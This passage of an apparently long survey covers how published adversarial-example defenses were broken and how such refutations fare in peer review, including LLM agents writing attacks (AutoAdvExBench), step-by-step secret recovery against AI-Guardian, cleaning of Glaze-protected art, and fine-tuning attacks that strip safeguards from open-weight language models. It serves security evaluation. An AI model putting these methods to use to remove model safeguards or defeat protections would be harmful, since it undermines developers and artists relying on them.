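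It is less clear how much of this success came from orthogonality. On the three detectors where the team ran both attacks, the selective version also succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at the larger bound. At the smaller bound, it succeeded 83% of the time against dense layer analysis, compared with 37% for the orthogonal version. The results also do not include a carefully tuned weighted sum, so it is unclear whether older tools would have been enough. The researchers warned against applying their attack to new defenses without first understanding how those defenses work.

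ICLR accepted the work of Bryniarski and colleagues in 2022 as a poster, the usual form of acceptance, which went to 866 of the 1,095 accepted papers. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview*, that year's review form scored technical and empirical novelty separately. Separate scores should help attack papers, because a reviewer can give a known method a low score for technical novelty and still credit a surprising result. The acceptance does not show how the paper scored on either.

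### Testing the test

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) introduced a way to identify some weak attacks without breaking the defense. The evaluator plants an adversarial example in a copy of the defended network and checks whether the designers' attack finds one. Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini had also worked on the thirteen breaks of 2020.

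For each test image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Make two groups of altered copies. One group stays well inside the allowed bound, and the other sits exactly on its edge.
2. Run both groups through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the first group one label and the second group another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
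4. Run the designers' attack on the modified network, starting from the original image. Every copy on the edge of the bound is now an adversarial example, so the attack has something to find.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If random guessing also succeeds, the test was too easy to mean much.

The new layer keeps the logits in the same range as before, so an attack that worked poorly with very large logits will still work poorly.

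Detectors need two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the planted examples must also evade the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, for instance if the detector rarely flags the modified network's images. The second version therefore requires an adversarial example that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

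Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses. This was a different group from the thirteen in 2020, though both included k-winners-take-all. The original attacks failed the test for eleven defenses. Earlier attacks, some by members of this team, had already broken nine of these, and the team broke the other two with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks passed the test, which is important because a test that every attack fails would be useless. Passing does not prove that an attack is good enough, because the attack may find the planted example and still miss one in the original network.

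Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted to change what counts as a refutation. A mathematician can reject a proof by saying "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9", without proving that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense usually have to produce working adversarial examples, which is more like disproving the theorem. The researchers argue that a failed test should be enough for readers to stop trusting the evaluation, although the defense might still work.

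A standard test would make criticizing a defense less work and move much of the criticism to before publication. A reviewer could ask for the test result instead of spending weeks on an attack. A failed test would not show how robust the defense is. Only a better attack would show that, and the designer could respond to the failed test by running one. But the burden would then be on the designer, who is making the claim.

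Two workshops accepted Zimmermann and colleagues' paper in April 2022, and NeurIPS accepted it in September. The same conference published *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022), which presents a related aid that checks a running attack for signs of trouble, such as vanishing gradients.

### Asking language models to break defenses

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do all of an attacker's work. They gave language models the code of published image defenses and asked them to write attacks. ICML accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

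The team started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server in ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defense papers, and a check by hand left 211 distinct defenses with public code. After a few hours' work on each, the team got the code for only 46 of those papers to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some of the 46 papers had several implementations, which gave 51 in total. The team added 24 defenses from an online course, rewritten to be as easy to analyze as possible.

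For each defense, the agent may receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within a fixed bound. Scoring needs no human judgment, because the benchmark runs the defense on the altered images. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls to less than half its level on the originals.

The preprint shows where agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four stages and recorded how many of the 51 real defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got through at each:

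| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients exist | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Failures at later stages looked more like those of human designers. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient that added up the pixels. Giving the model an earlier attack paper on the same defense did not help much.

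The ICML version has stronger results. Carlini and colleagues report that their best group of agents together broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The exercises alone show little of the progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4. The two models broke 75% and 79% of the exercises, respectively, but 13% and 30% of the real defenses.

These figures are from 2025 and almost certainly understate what an agent could do now, because today's models are much better at long programming tasks. Researchers have also moved on to automating the invention of new attack algorithms, as in *Claudini* (2026), which deals with attacks on language models.

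### Whether the packaging changes the reception

In the preprint of their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues wrote that researchers typically do not regard breaking one defense as a "research contribution", and that published attack papers tend to expose new kinds of failure in eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses at once. They were giving an impression, not a count of decisions, to argue that their benchmark was hard but not hopeless. Their impression still carries some weight because few people have submitted more papers of this kind.

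The acceptances are consistent with their view but don't prove it. Every paper in this group covered several defenses and also offered something reusable, so breadth may explain the acceptances as much as reusability does. Rejected papers of the same type would mostly go unseen. Croce and colleagues thank the reviewers of both rounds of the NeurIPS 2021 track for datasets and benchmarks, which suggests that RobustBench was not accepted on its first submission. Those reviewers prompted a more balanced discussion of standard and adaptive attacks, so they seem to have noticed the main weakness of a fixed test.

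There are good reasons to prefer a reusable tool to a paper that breaks one defense, since such a paper mainly helps people who might have used that defense. Tramèr's team spent two months breaking thirteen defenses, and a reviewer of their paper had asked for automatic attacks. AutoAttack can test defenses developed after its paper came out, and designers can run it without being experts.

But a preference for tools can leave useful work undone. Before RobustBench, the website RobustML relied on volunteers to submit independent attacks, but Croce and colleagues found that submissions were too infrequent to keep the site up to date. Low rewards are a likely reason, although Croce and colleagues did not study the cause. A researcher who breaks one defense with PGD and a corrected setting may have to wait for more defenses to break, add a method that the break did not need, or leave the result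 unpublished. Meanwhile, others may build on the broken defense.

Large-scale testing also gives less information about each defense. AutoAttack's results show that a defense's reported accuracy was too high, but usually not which design choice caused the mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark does not definitively break the original defense, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings for it. Someone still has to check the original carefully before telling its users to abandon it.

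The defenses that most need individual attention are often the ones that standard tools cannot handle. RobustBench excludes randomized defenses and those with optimization loops because they require custom attacks. An attack built for one unusual defense may be correct and hard to find, but useless against other defenses. If reviewers insist on a reusable method, designers can reduce the chance of a published refutation by making their defense unusual.

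## Breaks that remained preprints, workshop papers or blog posts

A researcher who breaks one defense with known tools can make the result public without a conference. Posting a paper on arXiv, which hosts research papers without peer review, takes a few days, and a blog post takes less time. Carlini used both in 2024 to report a break of a defense whose paper IEEE S&P had accepted.

### An accuracy no classifier can reach

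In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a filter that removes adversarial noise from an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

One of their results on MNIST was impossible. They reported over 60% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. The designers of the error-correcting codes that Tramèr's team broke in 2020 had made the same mistake, since an attacker with that bound can turn every image into one solid gray image *g*. Carlini used this argument against Sabre in the blog post about IEEE S&P 2024. If *F* is the classifier, then

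$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[F(g)=y\big]\ \le\ \max_{c}\Pr[y=c]\ \approx\ \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The ceiling would be 10% if all ten digits were equally common, but it is about 11% because MNIST's test set has slightly more ones than any other digit. The 2019 evaluation guidelines contain the same argument.

For the attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and a screenshot of the Sabre paper and asked what looked wrong. GPT-4 found the same problem, though it misread the accuracy at a perturbation of 0.5 as about 92.66%. Both that figure and the one in the Sabre paper are far too high.

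Diallo and Patras objected to the use of a language model to judge research. They called the gray-image argument "theoretically sound" but answered that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". This reply concedes the point, because robust accuracy depends on the worst image within the bound, and here a plain gray image is known in advance to be bad enough. If PGD can't find anything as effective as that image, it is not working on that network.

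A second warning sign in the paper was that Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. On Speech Commands, a set of short recordings, its accuracy was 83.57% with no attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so an attacked recording can come out cleaner than the original. But Carlini pointed out that leaving the recordings unchanged, which an attacker can always do, would have been a stronger attack than the ones they ran, so the true robust accuracy could not have been above 83.57%.

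The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an adaptive attack. Diallo and Patras had written that Sabre was about as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. They explained that by "adaptive" they meant attacks that choose the best of several existing methods for each input, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. The definition in the 2018 ICML paper was six years old by then, and a reviewer who knew it could have asked for an attack designed against Sabre.

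### Four versions of the code

A bug in the test code had produced Sabre's high reported accuracy. Sabre's filter is differentiable, so PGD could have used its real gradient. The test code instead wrapped the filter in BPDA, which discarded that gradient and is meant for steps that have no useful one. Carlini removed the wrapper by editing one line, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at a perturbation bound of 0.3. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the same edit reduced accuracy to 0%.

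According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras accepted this result but said that the released code was incomplete. They supplied a second version, which first rounded each pixel, to 0 or 1 on MNIST and to one decimal place on CIFAR-10. Their paper did not mention rounding and described the defense as differentiable from end to end. To preserve that property, they had written their own rounding function. If *u* is the pixel's value in units of the rounding step, their code works out to roughly

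$$r(u) = \mathrm{round}(u) - e\,u$$

where *e* is a small constant. The slope is −*e* almost everywhere. A larger pixel value should give a larger rounded value, so the gradient points an attacker the wrong way. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

This time, Carlini added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding step. The attack then succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, on a model he trained himself because the designers had not provided one. On MNIST, it succeeded only 21% of the time. The MNIST defense rounded pixels to black or white, which is an old defense, and a 2017 paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against that rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack on MNIST succeeded every time, so rounding to black or white had apparently provided nearly all of the remaining protection.

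Diallo and Patras answered that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment, but they did not describe it. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the IEEE S&P program chairs for help getting the details. Several exchanges with the chairs did not get him the details either. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, Carlini published the blog post and the first version of the attack paper. Diallo still presented Sabre at the conference.

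A third version of the code followed in late May, with about 300 changed lines and a trained CIFAR-10 model. It rounded values inside the filter to eight levels without smoothing, so the gradient was zero, PGD made no progress, and accuracy under attack appeared to be 90%. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial images, turned it back on to test them, and measured 0% accuracy.

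In June, Diallo and Patras released a fourth version with no rounding. Their own PGD attack raised the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the direction of each attack step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The designers told Carlini that this fourth version matched the experiments in their paper, which contradicts their earlier statement that rounding was a necessary component they had accidentally left out of the first release. Carlini also doubts that the fourth version produced the published results, because the paper reports 93% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rather than 100%.

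Most of what is public about this exchange comes from Carlini. He printed a reply from Diallo and Patras in full, but they wrote it in response to an early draft about flaws in the evaluation, and it does not cover the later code changes. They also did not confirm that the images from the fourth break worked. The breaks depend much less on his account, because each is a small edit to published code that other researchers can repeat.

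### AI-Guardian and its secret trigger

IEEE S&P had published a defense with a similar error the year before. Its designers, Zhu, Zhang and Chen, called it AI-Guardian. It relies on a secret trigger, which consists of a mask *M* that hides some pixels and a pattern *Z* that fills them in. The designers trained a network *f* to classify ordinary images correctly but to give a different, scrambled label whenever the trigger is present. A secret permutation *P* determines which label replaces which. To classify an image, the defense adds the trigger and then unscrambles the answer:

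$$t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z, \qquad g(x) = P^{-1}\big[f(t(x))\big]$$

The attacker can compute the gradients of *f* and query the defended model *g* for its scores, but does not know *M*, *Z* or *P*. An adversarial example made for *f* alone should fail against *g*.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three secrets:

1. To find the mask, query the defended model with a black image, then with images that each have a single white pixel. If the scores don't change, the mask hides that pixel. For MNIST, this takes 785 queries.
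2. To find the permutation, use only the public network. Its training makes it unusually easy to push images of one class toward the scrambled label for that class. Try every pair of classes with ten steps of PGD, and pick the easiest target for each.
3. To find the pattern, run gradient descent until a guess reproduces the defended model's scores. The queries from the first step can be reused.

Carlini tried the recovery on 100 newly trained models, and it worked perfectly every time. On the designers' own models, the full attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time at a bound of 0.25, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers had claimed 98% robustness. They shared their code with Carlini, commented on a draft, and acknowledged that the attack worked.

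As with Sabre, a reader could have found the problem in the published graphs. A bound of 1.0 lets an attacker replace any MNIST image with any other, so an attack should always succeed. The designers reported a success rate of at most about 30% at a bound of 2.0 (Carlini's blog post gives 2.5). They also showed one attack succeeding 20% of the time at a bound of 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0, even though the larger bound allows every change the smaller one does.

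Carlini wrote that the break required no new ideas. The paper's main question was whether GPT-4 could act as a research assistant, and GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under his direction. The break was therefore a case study in a subject of wider interest, and presenting it that way may be the easiest way to find readers for a refutation of one defense.

### A defense broken on video

In 2020, Carlini broke a defense that CCS was about to publish. Carlini (2020) says in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* that he typically writes a short paper, puts it on arXiv and moves on. This time, he also recorded his screen for the two and a half hours the break took, because he thought that people greatly overestimated how hard it is to break a defense.

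The target was the honeypot defense of Shan and colleagues, one of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues later broke. It plants a weakness in a network during training. Attacks tend to exploit this weakness, which produces a pattern of neuron activity that the detector checks for. Shan and colleagues claimed an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack they had tried. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

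In the recording, Carlini spent about 20 minutes on setup and had reproduced the designers' result with a standard attack after 44 minutes. The AUC was down to 0.40 after 72 minutes and 0.017 by the end. Carlini (2020) reports in the accompanying note, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, that the first successful attack used the ordinary weighted sum of the classifier's and the detector's losses. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

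The defense's designers had given Carlini their code before the conference, so they had time to respond to his break. They added randomness and more layers to the defense in their final paper, and Carlini did not test the new version. Of the breaks in this section, this one improved the published record the most, because the designers changed the defense before the conference paper was published.

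The second half of the recording shows an early form of orthogonal projected gradient descent, an attack that Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, later developed in full. The honeypot defense they broke ignores a random sample of neurons, so it was apparently the amended version. The idea first appeared in a short preprint about one detector and was published at ICLR after the team had developed it into a named method and tested it on four detectors.

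### Adversarial logit pairing

Researchers other than Carlini also published breaks this way. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, March 2018) proposed a penalty that trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. The paper reported the best robust accuracy yet on ImageNet, including 27.9% against an attacker with full access to the network.

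In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a model released by the designers of adversarial logit pairing. They used more attack steps than the designers had, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They called their paper, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, a note. The designers replied that their published results came from other models, which they had not released.

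This reply left the question partly open. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one model, trained with the penalty but without ordinary adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended using the two together. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models and also tested two methods from the same paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of pairs of unaltered images closer together, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

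The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with default settings and under the team's strongest version of PGD. The perturbation bound is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where the usual bound is 8/255.

| Training method | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
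| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Both together | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

The two methods that required little compute gave almost no protection. They had looked robust on MNIST because the default attack uses one starting point and moves each pixel by only 0.01 per step. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 starting points and steps of about 0.2.

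Adversarial logit pairing seemed to help a little. On CIFAR-10, it kept 3.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack than adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the most robust combination kept 16.5%, compared with 16.3% for adversarial training alone, but lost 4.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracy of a different model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. The researchers could not tell whether the small gains were real robustness or only made the attack harder to carry out.

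The July note was therefore right about the model it tested, but readers could easily have concluded from it that the method was worthless in every form. Mosbach and colleagues corrected that impression at a NeurIPS 2018 workshop on security. Kannan and colleagues never revised their arXiv paper, which still contains the original results and lists no conference. It is unclear whether they ever submitted it to one, so the defense may have had no more formal standing than the note that refuted it.

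### The missing rejections

Conferences may have rejected some of these breaks, or the researchers may never have submitted them. Carlini's routine suggests that he often didn't submit his. Rejections are harder to investigate. OpenReview, where ICLR posts its reviews, has not yielded a clear example of a rejected paper whose reviewers dismissed the break of a published defense as unoriginal.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) might have met that objection. It targeted the defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. That defense combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives each image at several noisy resolutions. The evidence for it was unusually persuasive. When the network was attacked, the adversarial noise came to resemble the attacker's target class, suggesting that the network had learned what that class looks like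 to a person. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* still found gradient masking and broke the defense with standard techniques.

The break appeared as a "short note", and no public reviews of it have turned up. The defense was a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, so a critic had little reason to seek a more prestigious venue. The note needed a correction after one of the defense's designers found a bug that had made the attack look stronger than it was.

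The lack of a clear rejection is only weak evidence that such rejections are rare. Rejected breaks are hard to find among thousands of other rejected submissions because their titles may not include "attack" or "broken". NeurIPS and ICML keep most reviews of rejected papers private. Researchers who expect a complaint about novelty may also not submit, which leaves no record. The 2016 rejection from Euro S&P is still the clearest case, though only Carlini has described it.

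Two other breaks of single defenses suggest that reviewers may prefer papers that break several. *Are Odds Really Odd?* broke one detector and has no known venue beyond arXiv, while NeurIPS accepted a paper by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) that broke the same detector and twelve other defenses. Similarly, a short preprint broke the honeypot defense, and a conference paper about several detectors followed. Both later papers offered much more than the earlier ones, so their acceptance does not prove that reviewers would have rejected the single breaks.

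### Whether a bug report deserves a conference slot

Readers who use peer review as a filter will find a defense published at a conference but may miss a preprint that refutes it. This does the most harm to people outside the field, who can't easily tell a serious preprint from a careless one. For example, IEEE S&P's reviewers approved Sabre's 60% figure, while the gray-image argument against it appeared on a personal website.

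But the case against accepting every such refutation at a conference is strong, and Carlini himself has made a large part of it. In the honeypot note, he wrote that when a break amounts to "apply gradient descent", it offers "few generalizable lessons" beyond the failure of one idea. He described the first attack on Sabre as too simple to be interesting and saw nothing new to learn from the third. Several reviewers would have spent hours on a paper whose main result was a one-line edit, and its audience would have been people considering Sabre.

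Conference review would also have been slow. Carlini broke the third version of Sabre on the day he received it and updated his preprint at once. A conference paper would have described code that the designers had already replaced. Review also doesn't guarantee that a break is correct. The faulty attack on stochastic activation pruning appeared in an ICML best paper, and the error stayed there for two years. Designers have often been a more useful check than reviewers. AI-Guardian's designers confirmed the attack on it, and a designer of the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defense found the bug.

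These are good reasons to keep most bug reports out of the main program, but someone who reads only the original paper may not learn about the bug. A correction attached to that paper would reach such readers more reliably than a separate publication. Some researchers have proposed a dedicated track for corrections.

Critics also have little reason at present to break published defenses. Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could break defenses like Sabre, and he finds it "wild" that dozens are not racing to do so. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a defense from a top security conference before he does. Critics can also lose some goodwill by publishing a break. Several people Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publishing his post on Sabre, and he did not expect it to make him any friends.

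Formal publication would not solve the whole problem, however. Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses in the NeurIPS 2020 paper. That paper's refutation of ME-Net had passed peer review four years earlier, but neither they nor Sabre's reviewers made proper use of it. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that they had known ME-Net was broken, though their paper did not mention it. They said they had included ME-Net because it resembled Sabre and performed well in its designers' original tests. They also attributed the break to AutoAttack, which they had run on Sabre, but Tramèr's team had broken ME-Net with a custom attack.

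## Two critiques accepted at ICLR 2025: art protection tools and open-weight model safeguards

ICLR 2025 accepted two papers that broke published protections with methods about as ordinary as those that broke Sabre. One paper tested tools that artists use to stop image generators from copying their style. The other tested safeguards for language models whose weights anyone can download. Carlini coauthored both. Neither paper relied mainly on a new attack or covered more than three defenses.

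### Adversarial examples made by artists

Anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image generator, or train it further, on those pictures and then generate new images in the same style. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, slightly alters an artwork before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a generator trained on the altered picture is meant to learn the wrong style. This reverses the usual roles, because the defender (the artist) makes the adversarial example and the attacker (the imitator) owns the model it has to fool.

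In simplified form, Glaze looks for a change δ to the artwork *x* that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that } \delta \text{ is barely visible}$$

Φ is the part of a generator that turns an image into a list of features, and Ω(*x*, *T*) is a copy of the artwork that software has redrawn in another style, *T*. The altered picture still looks like the artist's work to a person, but its features resemble those of the redrawn copy. Tramèr's team used much the same idea in 2020, when it altered a photograph so that its logits matched those of a clean one.

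Two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, also add small perturbations. Anti-DreamBooth is designed mainly for personal photographs, to stop people from generating fake pictures of someone.

Art protection tools have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, because an imitator can download a protected picture and keep it until a better attack appears. The artist cannot recall that copy, whereas a company can replace a classifier that fails.

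### The user study

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested all three tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Glaze's protection worked when they fine-tuned a generator with the script that Glaze's designers had used, but much less well with a popular public script, even though they had not yet tried to remove it. They then tried several ways of removing the protection from a picture before training on it, including image upscaling, which enlarges a picture and fills in the missing detail.

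Judging whether an attack on Glaze worked was harder than judging an attack on a classifier, because an imitation of an artist's style has no correct label. Glaze's designers had relied on surveys, in which 93% of artists rated the protection successful. They had also disputed an earlier attack, IMPRESS. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that the attack had little effect except on well-known historical artists whose work was already in the generator's training data, and that the IMPRESS evaluation had other problems. A new critique based only on automatic measures of image similarity would have invited the same reply.

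Hönig and colleagues therefore asked people to compare images. They chose 10 artists, including contemporary ones, and wrote 10 prompts. For each artist and prompt, they made one picture with a generator trained on cleaned-up protected art and another with a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five annotators judged each pair, choosing the picture with better quality or the one that better matched the artist's style. Each combination of protection tool and cleaning method thus received 500 judgments on each question.

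*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* defines the success rate as the share of judgments that favored the picture made from protected art. The rate would be close to 0% if the protection worked perfectly, because that picture would nearly always look worse, and about 50% if the protection did nothing, because annotators would be guessing. The most effective cleaning method had a median success rate above 40% for each of the three tools.

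A rate of 40% means that annotators preferred the imitation of unprotected art in three comparisons out of five, so the cleaned-up pictures were slightly less useful to an imitator than unprotected ones. But artists use Glaze to make imitation fail, and making it slightly worse doesn't achieve that. An imitator can also try several cleaning methods and keep the best result.

The annotators were crowd workers, whereas Glaze's designers had surveyed artists. An artist may notice lost brushwork that a crowd worker would miss. But someone selling imitations mostly needs to satisfy buyers, who are probably more like crowd workers than artists.

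Hönig and colleagues emphasize that "low-effort" and "off-the-shelf" techniques were enough to break the protections. Like the team that broke thirteen defenses in 2020, they treat the use of known methods as part of the finding. The ease of the break also matters in practice, because most people who copy an artist's style are not researchers. A break that required an expert would have left many artists protected, but this one needs only public software, so imitators may already have been getting around the protections.

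### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about the attack before publishing it. In an undated note on its website, the Glaze team thanked them for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the results responsibly. The team tested its own copy of the best cleaning method and confirmed that the method significantly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had "some impact" on version 2.0.

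The team's technical objection was that the method removes some of the art along with the protection. It replaces many of a picture's pixels with a model's predictions, so an imitator who removes more of Glaze also loses more of the style. According to the team, the damage was worst for faces and for textured or high-contrast art, while pictures with smooth, flat colors were more vulnerable to imitation.

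This objection weakened when Hönig and colleagues shared their code. The Glaze team added an update acknowledging that the original code produced better images than its own copy had. An inexact copy had given a misleading result, as in the attack on stochastic activation pruning, but this time the error made the defense look stronger. The team still found that the attack's effect varied a lot between artists, with anime and cartoons among the more vulnerable styles.

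The team released version 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks against the attack, and said it was planning a stronger update. It reported that version 2.1 protected better than earlier versions, but did not claim to have stopped the attack.

The two sides disagreed most about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The Glaze team took the paper's key message to be that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". The team replied that antivirus scanners and spam filters are useful even though they regularly fail, and that artists know they will have to update their tools and protect their pictures again. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim, warning that such tools "cannot reliably protect artists" and calling for other kinds of protection.

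The comparison with antivirus software is only partly convincing. An updated scanner protects the whole computer from then on, while an updated Glaze protects only the copies an artist posts afterward. An artist who would post a picture anyway loses little by using Glaze. The tool does harm if it persuades someone to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and the user study did not measure how often that happens.

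Hönig and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight at an ICML 2024 workshop on generative AI and law before ICLR 2025 accepted it.

### LightShed and newer protections

LightShed, a more specialized attack on Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, followed at USENIX Security in 2025. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio's announcement of the work, Glaze makes an artist's style harder for a model to extract, while NightShade tries to corrupt the model by linking the style to unrelated concepts. LightShed learns what the tools' perturbations look like in order to detect and remove them. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed recognized pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy, and that the two tools had been downloaded almost nine million times in total.

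The two attack papers complemented each other. Hönig and colleagues had shown that general-purpose software could weaken the protections, which made the break important for ordinary users. LightShed was a dedicated tool, which gave a security conference a new method to evaluate. Its designers also said they wanted to help artists by working toward protections that could withstand advanced attackers.

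The critique did not stop other researchers from trying to improve the perturbations. *StyleGuard*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, proposes a new version and acknowledges that cleaning methods, including the one that worked best in the user study, had "successfully attacked" the earlier tools. The critique therefore changed which attacks a new protection is expected to withstand.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

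The second critique concerns open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a short round of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Developers cannot monitor or block users who have the weights, so any protection has to be part of the model.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two defenses meant to make fine-tuning attacks fail. The first, Representation Noising (RepNoise; Rosati and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), trains a model so that harmful questions and answers produce something close to random noise in its internal layers. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that more aggressive training settings could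 defeat the defense.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed the second defense, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR first suppresses dangerous knowledge in a model and then trains the model to resist simulated attacks. Leaving out details, it chooses the weights θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

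Here *a*(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack *a*, drawn from a collection 𝒜. The first loss is high if the attacked model has regained the harmful ability, and the second is high if the model has lost useful abilities. This resembles adversarial training, with simulated changes to the weights instead of to an image. However, adversarial training looks for the worst change within a bound, while TAR averages over the attacks that its designers chose to simulate, so an attack unlike any of those may still work.

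### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the designers' own tests. For RepNoise, they used the released model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original code used the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

Rosati and colleagues' published results fell within the range of the new ones, so their report was accurate. But at two of the three training settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

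TAR's results varied in the same way. The test used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. After TAR, the model scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

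An attacker can rerun a failed attack. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A designer who tries it once has an 80% chance of concluding that the defense holds, but an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The designer's single result would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence of how safe the model is.

### Other details that changed the result

The two defenses were also sensitive to other choices in the evaluation:

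| What Qi and colleagues changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Used a standard training library instead of the designers' own code | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Adjusted the training settings slightly | Not the focus of this test | A less reliable attack became consistently successful |
| Formatted the questions as a chat and read the full answers | Not tested | The first released version scored above 45% instead of about 25%, with no fine-tuning |
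| Fine-tuned only on data without the harmful material | Most of the harmful ability returned after 100 examples | Most of the accuracy returned |

The result in the first row closely matches what happened to Glaze, whose protection also depended on which fine-tuning script an imitator used. In both cases, the protection depended partly on a training program the designers had written or chosen, and people outside their laboratory are more likely to use the standard one.

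The chat test exposed a problem with the usual scoring procedure, which takes as the model's answer whichever letter from A to D it is most likely to give as the first word of its reply. In the chat format, the model often wrote a full sentence instead. Those replies, when read by GPT-4o or a person, showed that the model had kept more of its knowledge than the standard score suggested.

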